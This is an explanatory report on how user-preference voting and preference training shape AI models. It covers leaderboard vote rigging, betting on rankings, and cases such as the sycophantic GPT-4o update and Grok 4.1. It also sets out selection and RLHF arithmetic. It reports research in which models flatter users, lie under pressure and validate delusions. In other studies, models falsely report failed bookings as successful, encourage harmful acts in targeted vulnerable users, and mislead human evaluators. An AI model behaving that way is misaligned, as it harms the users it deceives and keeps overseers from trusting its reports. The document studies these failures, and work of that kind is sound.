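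In a simulation, moving the second-ranked model into first place took about 700 votes and about 45,000 prompts. Moving the fifth-ranked model there took about 3,100 votes and about 206,000 prompts. The manipulator needed far more prompts than votes because any one model appears in only a small share of contests. The researchers assumed that a manipulator could usually tell which answers came from the target model, and their tests suggested that this was realistic.

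*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that a few hundred votes could be enough to raise a model's rank, because votes between two other models also affect it. The false votes in the contest between A and C helped B for the same reason.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, connect this weakness directly to the Borda count. They added dishonest votes to about 100,000 public votes from Arena, covering 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes were often enough to raise a model two or three places. With up to 10,000 dishonest votes, 23 models rose more than ten places, and the largest gain was 20. Models already near the top were harder to move, partly because they had been in more contests.

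Adding near-copies of other models also raised a model's rank in this data. Ten copies of a suitable rival moved one model from 19th place to fourth, although most gains were between one and seven places. Voters could change the order without lying, by concentrating on prompts that suited one model. Combining the three tactics raised a model by as many as 45 places.

None of these simulations shows what it would cost to manipulate Arena today, because Arena has many more votes than the public dataset and a manipulator would have to get past its defenses. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues did their work, Arena had bot protection, limits on how often someone could vote, and detection of malicious users. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. The researchers concluded that these measures substantially raise the cost of an attack. The measures make it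 harder for one person to pose as thousands, but they are less effective against a large group of real people who each cast a few dishonest votes.

A developer has little reason to rig its own private test of unreleased versions, because that would only mislead it about which version people prefer. It has more reason to rig the public ranking after release.

There is no confirmed public case of a rater gaining by misreporting preferences on Arena. The site's staff said in early 2025 that they knew of no attempts. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have manipulated votes and profited from bets on the result, but Arena's staff replied that its protections would have filtered out such votes. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the ranking is free of manipulation, because successful manipulation would look much like ordinary voting, and outsiders can't see the account data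 that might reveal it.

### Betting on the leaderboard

People with no connection to an AI company can now make money from a change in Arena's ranking. On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, they can buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, such as Google having the top-ranked model at the end of the month. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), Polymarket's monthly contracts on the leading company drew about $202 million in trading between August 2025 and October 2026. Trading peaked at $36 million in December 2025 and was $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's contracts on individual models drew about $12 million over the same period.

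These totals overstate what a manipulator could win, because the same contract can change hands many times. A large purchase would also push up the price and reduce the profit. Still, some bettors could make far more from a result than from any rating job.

Many bettors try to profit from better information. *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (Hindustan Times, 2025, republished from the Wall Street Journal) describes a day trader who made $10,000 in a few hours after noticing that others had misread an online ranking. That kind of betting doesn't harm the leaderboard, but bettors can also vote, which lets them influence the rankings they bet on. Researchers studied this conflict well before AI leaderboards existed, for example in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014).

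The December 2026 contracts settle on Arena's text leaderboard without its adjustment for style, so extra length and formatting can affect who gets paid. Manipulation would be most tempting in a close race. On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led its sister model Argon by 11 points. Closing that gap could have changed the result of a Kalshi contract, which names a single model, but not Polymarket's contract on the leading company, because Google's models held the top three places.

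Removing false votes later may not be enough if people have already profited from them, as a case from music shows. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* (2026), published by Castle, a company that sells bot detection, describes a song that briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026. The prediction market Kalshi paid out on bets that the song would reach number one. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth. Traders had put the chance of a number one at about 2.5%, so some buyers could have made around 20 times their stake. Nobody has publicly shown that a bettor bought the streams, and there is no evidence that the singer was involved.

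Arena's policy on testing models, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows adjustments to how often models appear for the sake of "leaderboard integrity", but doesn't mention bets or vote fraud. Castle recommends that prediction markets delay payment while a ranking is under review for fraud, and cap the size of a market at the cost of manipulating the ranking. Delaying payment would have helped in the Spotify case. The cap is harder to apply to Arena, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of what manipulation would cost there.

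## What happened when companies released the version that users preferred?

A company can collect many honest votes and still regret the version it releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version within days of releasing it. In November 2025, xAI released a version of Grok that users clearly preferred, but it gave in to users' mistakes about three times as often as Grok 4. Meta won a high place on Arena with one version of Llama 4 Maverick and released a different one. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the users who liked it best got it back for six months. It is much easier to establish that people preferred these versions than to find out why, or whether the preference caused the problems that followed.

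### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on Friday 25 April flattered users. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night, staff responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, because this was quicker than replacing the model. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

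Users' preferences had influenced this version twice, through the thumbs signal in training and the A/B test before launch.

OpenAI's explanation of the training problem is that the new changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small invented example shows how this could happen without anyone noticing. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.3 higher on the new signals. If the new signals carry a share w of the total weight, the flattering answer earns more reward when

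0.3w > 0.2(1 − w)

which is true when w is above 0.4. Now suppose that three changes each give 15% of the weight to signals of this kind. One change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, and so do any two. All three together bring w to 0.45, and training starts to favor flattery. A team that tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

The real update also included fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

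There is only moderate evidence that the thumbs signal caused the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Its account does not report retraining the same model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two, which could have settled the question.

The evidence about the launch decision is much better, because OpenAI itself said that users' reactions had outweighed its testers' doubts. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, rightly attributes the failure to a signal that OpenAI could not measure, but the testers had noticed that something was off without measuring it. The A/B test gave OpenAI a reason to overrule them, although it didn't make the model flattering.

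### The version called HH

Employees gave The New York Times a fuller account, which differs from OpenAI's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former staff, report that engineers created many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each trained slightly differently. The company picked a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety, then tested them on users. The standout was a version that staff came to call HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

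OpenAI's statement describes a single candidate that passed a test. In the Times's account, several candidates competed, which makes the episode a clearer case of selection by preference. When the finalists have all done well on the other tests, the choice between them depends on what users like. Suppose there were five finalists, and the correlation between how flattering a version was and how much users liked it was 0.5. On average, the most popular of the five would be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in popularity, and so about 0.58 standard deviations above the mean in flattery, even if nobody had aimed for a flattering version.

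The two accounts also differ on the warning. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The team found that HH praised users too much and tried too hard to keep conversations going. Both accounts could be literally true, since a team can notice a fault that isn't on its checklist. If the employees are right, though, staff had identified the specific problem before the launch, and "slightly off" understates what they found.

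The Times is more definite than OpenAI about the cause. Teams that examined what went into HH reportedly found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The article doesn't explain how the teams established this, so it adds some support for OpenAI's early assessment but is much weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

After the launch, people immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal" cafe that the idea had potential. This reaction seemed to contradict the A/B test, but it came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and neither account gives an average rating from after the launch. People may have enjoyed the praise until they saw the model praising everyone else, or most users may have gone on liking HH without posting about it. The second possibility is more worrying for a company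 that relies on votes, because a longer or larger test would then have favored HH just as strongly.

The rollback left some of the flattery in place. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, although chief executive Sam Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could only choose between whole versions, and going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

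Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH can't account for most of these crises, because it was in general use for only a few days. A list of cases also doesn't show how many of these people would have become ill while using a less agreeable model, but it does show that the users most affected by a chatbot's agreement may be too few to change the result of an A/B test.

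### Grok 4.1

Grok 4.1's 64.78% win rate in xAI's live test is one of the clearest preference results a company has published. The model also reached first place on Arena, where the version that reasons before answering scored 1483 and the version that answers at once scored 1465. Its predecessor, Grok 4, ranked 33rd. Grok 4.1 held first place for only a few hours, until Google released Gemini 3, which scored 1501, according to VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate*.

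An example that xAI published gives an idea of what users were choosing. A user wrote that they missed their cat so much it hurt. The old model replied with about 50 words of sympathy and asked for a favorite memory. The new one wrote more than twice as much, with more vivid detail and a heart at the end. The new reply is better as condolence, but it also told the user, "You gave them a good life, and they knew it," which the model had no way of knowing. Few people would object to unfounded reassurance about a cat, but it would be harmful if the user had asked whether they were right to stop taking a medicine.

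xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, reports two tests on which the new model did worse than Grok 4. The sycophancy test is one that Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic developed. A user asks a factual question and adds a wrong guess, for example that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4 went along with the suggestion 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned first and 23% when it didn't. xAI doesn't say how many questions it used, but even with 200, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

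The deception test, MASK, has 1,000 questions. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then separately asks what it believes. The model's first answer counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions, compared with 49% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 46% without. With that many questions, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The six-point rise with reasoning is therefore probably real, but the three-point rise without it could easily be noise.

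xAI had trained Grok 4.1 against both behaviors and says in the card that this worked. Since the scores are worse than Grok 4's, it presumably means that the model would have lied and flattered even more without that training.

Grok 4.1 did hallucinate much less than Grok 4 Fast. In non-reasoning mode with web search, 4.22% of its factual claims contained errors, down from 12.09%, according to VentureBeat. Errors on a set of 500 biography questions fell from 9.89% to 2.97%. The model had become more accurate when it looked something up for a user, but also more easily swayed when the user suggested a wrong answer. A company that checked only how accurately the model looked things up would have concluded that the version users preferred was also more truthful.

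The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that the push for emotional intelligence may have made the model more sycophantic. xAI's pursuit of preference could plausibly have caused this, but the explanation has at least three difficulties.

xAI had already used AI judges to train Grok 4.1's personality before users voted on it. The flattery may have come entirely from that training, in which case users only approved it. The live test also involved several preliminary builds, and xAI hasn't explained whether it used the votes to choose between them or just to confirm that the new model was better. The published comparisons use different baselines too. Users compared Grok 4.1 with whatever model was then serving them, the model card compares it with Grok 4, and the hallucination figures compare it with Grok 4 Fast. There may be no pair of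 versions for which both the users' preference and the change in sycophancy are public.

xAI could probably answer the question from its own records. If it ran the sycophancy test on each preliminary build, it could see whether users had tended to prefer the builds that gave in more often. If they hadn't, then the personality training is the more likely culprit.

xAI set a loose limit on dishonesty in its risk framework, a threshold of 50% on MASK, which Grok 4.1 met with a score of 49%. According to a critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company exceeded even this limit a week after publishing the framework, when it released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that this posed no serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant.

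### What changed in later versions of Grok

xAI changed its training before the next major release. For Grok 4.20, a language model judged how badly each training attempt had misbehaved, and xAI reduced the reward accordingly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes results for earlier versions, some of them from a new audit in which an AI system acts out long scenarios with the model:

| Behavior | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
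|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user's wrong guess | 7% | 19–23% | 4% |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 46–49% | 27% |
| Validates a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Cooperates with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Changes its answer to suit the user's opinion | 36% | Not reported | 35% |

The Grok 4.1 figures in the first two rows come from the Grok 4.1 model card. xAI had modified MASK by the time it tested Grok 4.20, so the MASK comparison is rough.

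The audit also found that Grok 4.1, the version users liked, was twice as likely as Grok 4 to validate a delusion and considerably more willing to help with misuse. Arena's voters strongly dislike refusals, so some of that willingness may have won it votes.

Most of these problems then shrank, which suggests that a developer can correct them if it decides to. The exception is the last row, where xAI asked real questions twice, such as what the model thinks of UFO sightings, once as a user who believes in aliens and once as a user who doesn't. Grok 4.20 gave substantially different answers about as often as Grok 4 had.

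The reason may lie in how the penalty works. A judge reading one conversation can see that the model has abandoned a correct answer about sodium bicarbonate, but not that it would have said the opposite to someone with the opposite opinion. Detecting that requires comparing two conversations. Users also see only their own conversations, so the believer and the skeptic may both be pleased with what they read, and an A/B test will count both as satisfied.

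Grok 4.20 isn't a controlled experiment either, because xAI changed many other things at the same time. xAI thought the gain in honesty might have come from better instruction-following, but it was more confident that anti-sycophancy training had made the model validate delusions less. The model card contains no preference results, so it doesn't show whether users liked the franker model less.

xAI later reported much lower rates, but it had changed the tests. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a sycophancy rate of 0.01%, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under the company's new trading name, SpaceXAI, gives 0.04%. Both figures come from a new internal test, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 23% is real. The dishonesty rates, 0.67% and 1.90% respectively, come from a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. Neither card repeats the test with believers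 and skeptics. The nearest equivalent is a measure of bias across opposing framings of a question, on which Grok 4.5 scored 20.4%.

These newer models also had a different purpose. When Grok 4.6 came out in August 2026, it was intended for coding and office work, and SpaceXAI had not yet added it to the consumer apps whose users had voted for Grok 4.1. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published in September, gives no figure for sycophancy or dishonesty.

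### Llama 4 Maverick's two versions

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that developers could download was different from the one that voters preferred. When Meta announced the model on 5 April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put Maverick in second place. Meta disclosed in small print that the score belonged to an experimental version optimized for conversation. The downloadable version came 32nd, with a score of about 1270, when LMArena added it to the ranking a few days later.

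A gap of nearly 150 points means voters would choose the experimental version over the released one about 70% of the time. Very little of the gap can be luck, since picking the best of Meta's 27 private versions would probably account for only about 20 points. The rest reflects a real preference for the experimental version.

Users liked the experimental version partly for its style. It wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis and enthusiasm, so adjusting Arena's scores for tone lowered its ranking.

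Meta said it experiments with many custom variants, and that this one was optimized for chat and happened to do well on Arena. It denied training on test questions, and attributed the uneven quality users reported to services that hadn't yet set the model up properly. LMArena said it had expected Meta to interpret its policy differently. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers for themselves, and it tightened its rules.

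Meta's defense is accurate in that its announcement did mention the conversational version, but a developer choosing a model by its rank would reasonably have assumed that the ranked model was the one available. Faulty setups don't easily explain a gap this large on Arena, since Meta said the two versions were different, though they might explain bad answers elsewhere in the first days.

This case is in one way the clearest evidence about preference of any here, because two versions with the same name faced the same pool of voters and the one Meta had optimized for conversation did much better. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from picking the best of many attempts, since Meta hasn't published the scores of the versions it discarded. It also doesn't show what would have happened if Meta had released the popular version for download. Meta released a different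 model, which suggests it thought developers wanted something other than what Arena's voters preferred, though the company never said so.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can also influence which old version survives. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many people objected immediately, some under the slogan "keep4o". They said the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within a week.

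User complaints almost certainly caused OpenAI to reverse its decision to retire the model, since the company gave them as its reason. It is less clear what the campaign showed about users in general, because people who miss a product are more likely to speak up than people who are content with its replacement. But the campaign did show how strongly some people felt, which a win rate doesn't measure.

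GPT-4o, the model users wanted back, was probably less safe than GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better at detecting signs of mental illness, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report these results, along with OpenAI's estimate after GPT-5's release that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

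Attachment could explain both the campaign to keep GPT-4o and the concern about it. People who depend on a chatbot for company will fight hardest to keep it, and they may also be most at risk from a model that agrees with everything. But many of GPT-4o's defenders used it for fiction or brainstorming and simply thought it wrote better. No public data show how many belonged to each group.

People who defended GPT-4o may not all have been defending the same model. OpenAI had released several updates under that name, including HH and GG. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, both in the ChatGPT app and through the API that developers use. When the researchers retested one API endpoint two months later, its behavior had completely reversed. Findings about "GPT-4o" from different months may therefore describe different behavior, and users who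 demand the old model back may not get the one they remember.

The campaign also affected GPT-4o's successors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI brought back a warmer tone and let users choose a personality, because people missed GPT-4o's friendliness. The same month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Altman said the company had by then mitigated the serious mental health problems. If so, OpenAI could offer the warmth without most of the harm. But the sequence looks uncomfortably like the one in April, because OpenAI again seems to have used a measure of use to move the model's personality back toward what people had liked before.

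OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and that their feedback had helped shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's support, because only subscribers could choose the model, and they had to select it from a menu. If one user in twenty was a subscriber, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. That is still a small minority, but given ChatGPT's size it could be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI had brought the model back in August because a minority of users felt strongly about it, then retired it in February, citing how few people used it. Usage may not have been the only consideration, since by November 2025 the company was facing five wrongful death lawsuits.

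## What does repeated selection by preference do to models?

A company that keeps the most popular of several versions also keeps that version's other traits, including ones nobody measured. If a trait tends to go with popularity, each release will shift it slightly, and these shifts can add up to a large change over a series of releases. Training a model on people's preferences can shift the same traits faster and further.

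### How selection moves traits that nobody scored

Suppose a lab has N versions of a model and knows how well each one scores with raters. The versions also differ in how readily they agree with the user, which the lab hasn't measured. Assume that the score and the trait follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. In standard deviations from the mean, a version's agreeableness is then ρ times its score, plus a remainder unrelated to the score. Picking the highest scorer raises the first part, while the remainder still averages zero. The expected shift in the trait is therefore

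shift = ρ × σ × m(N)

Here σ is the trait's standard deviation across the versions, and m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws.

With a correlation of 0.3 and ten versions, the winner will on average be 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations more agreeable than the mean. This change is small, since about a third of such versions would be more agreeable still. But the changes add up if the lab makes ten new versions of each winner, which vary as much as the first ten did, and picks again. After five rounds in total, the average shift is 2.3 standard deviations, a level that only about 1% of versions like the original ten would exceed. To get that far in a single round, the lab would have to choose from roughly 100 trillion versions.

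How far a trait shifts depends on its correlation with the measured score, which includes luck. If voting noise accounts for half the variance in measured scores, a correlation of 0.3 with true popularity becomes 0.21 with the measured score, and the shift per round falls to 0.33. The luck behind the winner's curse also slows the drift in other traits, so a lab that reduces it by collecting more votes will make those traits drift faster.

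The five-round figure depends on assumptions that often fail. A lab may start its next product from a new pretrained model and keep only part of what it selected. If half the accumulated shift survives each time, the drift levels off at about 0.9 standard deviations. The correlation may also change, because people who enjoy a little warmth may dislike a lot of it. A lab that tests for the trait can also reject the worst candidates before anyone votes.

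The same arithmetic applies to good traits. If raters tend to prefer more accurate versions, selection will raise accuracy even if the lab never measures it. Nobody appears to have published enough data on a company's discarded versions to estimate any of these correlations, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

### Choosing a version compared with training one

Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing one of 27 versions provides at most log2(27) ≈ 4.75 bits of information. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, but training can use 100,000 comparisons to make thousands of small updates. Much of that information is noise or repetition, but training can still teach a model how to treat particular kinds of question or user. Choosing among 27 versions can do little more than favor one overall manner over another, and it is limited to versions that already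 exist.

The effects of training and selection add up when the same taste drives both. Suppose that each round of training moves every candidate half a standard deviation toward agreement, and that users then pick the best of ten. Selection adds another 0.46, so five rounds move the model by 4.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 from selection alone.

Training can also strengthen the correlation between a version's popularity and its agreeableness. If the candidates differ mainly in how much weight their training gave to user feedback, those with the most weight on it will tend to be both the most popular and the most agreeable. At a correlation of 0.6, picking the most popular of ten versions adds 0.92 standard deviations of agreeableness per round. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o may be an example, since users' reactions were used partly to train it and partly to select it.

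### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

In the normal model, more selection never makes the thing that raters want worse. Experiments on reward models show that this can break down.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human ratings by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of those pairs. They then used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling to obtain answers that a small reward model scored highly, and scored the same answers with the gold model. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

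The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. The gain in gold score was

best-of-n: d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − c × ln d)

where a and c depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2c) and has vanished by twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

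Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall, because it would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the small model's.

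Larger reward models held up better, as did those trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely improved on guessing. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if a developer covered the same distance in k stages and trained a new reward model on fresh ratings at each stage. Under simplifying assumptions, the final gold score would be higher by c × d × ln k. This is a good reason to collect new ratings as a model changes, but they only bring the reward model back into line with the raters' preferences, including any preference for flattery.

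*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to them. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

Gains grow slowly with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about 40%. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-weight gold model and prompts from Arena, this formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains.

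Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward behaves much like picking the best of many normal draws using noisy comparisons. This supports the selection arithmetic as a description of the score. They didn't study unscored traits, and an AI model supplied all the preferences.

### When training makes a model more sycophantic

The reasoning about correlated traits also applies during training, which selects among answers instead of model versions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives exactly when training on a reward will make a model agree more often with a user's false belief.

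In idealized RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(b × r), where r is the answer's reward and b measures how hard the developer trains, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

Cov(A, e^(b × r)) / average of e^(b × r)

with both quantities calculated over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards.

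Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers get a reward of 1 while corrections get 0. Training raises agreement to 40% when b is 1 and to 65% when b is 2. If the model starts at 1% instead, agreement rises only to 2.7% when b is 1. The effect is therefore largest for models that are unsure how to respond.

Average rewards can mislead a developer who trains hard. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers get a reward of −1 and 10% are so charming that they get 3. Their average reward is −0.6, while every correction gets 0. Light training, with b at 0.3, lowers agreement from 20% to 19%. Harder training, with b at 1, raises it to 37%, because the few charming answers gain so much probability. A developer who checked only the average reward, or only a lightly trained model, would expect harder training to reduce agreement.

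Shapira and colleagues also relate the reward to raters' choices. If a Bradley–Terry model can fit the preferences perfectly, whether the average reward favors agreement depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. A few strong rejections of agreeing answers can therefore outweigh many narrow wins. For example, if raters choose agreement 55% of the time on nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time on the tenth, the average log-odds are negative and the reward will favor correction, even though agreement wins most pairs.

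To find out how common the problem is, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the chosen answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, where the reward models favored the correcting answers.

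Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement is

(1/b) × ln(m1/m0)

or zero if that is negative. Here m1 is the average of e^(b × r) among agreeing answers and m0 is the average among the others. In the first example the penalty is 1, which cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at 20%. They proved that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty gives the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They haven't tried it in training, although they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty and best-of-n sampling. A developer would also need a reliable way to tell which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them, and a model under training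 may learn to exploit that detector's mistakes.

The penalty also leaves in place any sycophancy in the starting model, such as the deference that Yao and colleagues found in pretrained models. To see when models start giving in to objections, they compared 13 checkpoints from five families of open models on multiple-choice questions. When a model answered correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models they could test mostly kept their answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

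Preference training didn't always make models more likely to give in. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most after instruction fine-tuning, and preference training then made it firmer. In OLMo 2, the tendency to give in grew at every training stage. Yao and colleagues mention another 2026 study, by Blank and colleagues, in which it grew mainly during preference training.

These results are compatible with the covariance condition, which allows preference training to reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. Preferences could also have influenced the models earlier, during instruction fine-tuning, because developers often take the example answers for that stage from chatbots already trained on preferences. The study didn't test this. Most of the models it covered had 7 or 8 billion weights, and its conversations were only two turns long.

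It also exposed a problem with measuring sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer. Post-training made the models two to twenty times firmer, measured by the log-odds gap between the preferred answer and the runner-up. A firmer model changes its answer less often when a prompt contains a wrong suggestion, even if the suggestion shifts the odds just as much. A lab that counted only changed answers could wrongly conclude that its more confident model was also less influenced by suggestions.

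### More convincing without being more correct

Training on approval could also make a model better at hiding its mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained for the task and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few easy tests.

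Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Training raised their approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The researchers also looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
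|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators had a financial reason to be careful on the story questions, where they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They also spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers. The trained story model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

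A partial replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, has since cast serious doubt on the story results. They inspected the code and found that it cut each story so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the story. Neither it nor the model being trained could determine which answer was right, so training could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

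When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that could process them, training with the Arena-style reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again in the new setup, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation.

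The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the replication changes what we can conclude from that. The experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward has the information needed to recognize a correct answer, not that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. This situation is rare in well-run training on short stories, but a rater who judges a medical answer without medical knowledge is in much the same position as the experiment's reward model.

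### Training on users' reactions

Micah Carroll, who co-wrote the replication, had already found stronger effects with a different kind of feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. These users talked through a personal problem, booked travel, decided whether to do something harmful, or discussed politics.

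Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the software sometimes failed, and users gave poor ratings when told, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of the trip. In the personal conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because the simulated users rewarded support for what they already wanted.

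In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the personal conversations rewarded this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Training can pick up much more specific behavior than selection between versions can. Suppose a version has a new behavior that changes nothing for 98% of users but raises approval among the vulnerable 2% from 50% to 100%. Its overall approval rises by one percentage point, and a company would need about 39,000 ratings of each version to detect that reliably. Training links each vulnerable user's thumbs-up to the answer that earned it, so the model can learn the behavior without any visible change in the average.

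The experiment shows what training can do when such users exist and the model can identify them, but not how many real users would behave this way. The researchers told the simulator which users would reward harmful answers, and had a language model write descriptions implying that those users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Real conversations would usually contain weaker clues.

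### Competing for an audience

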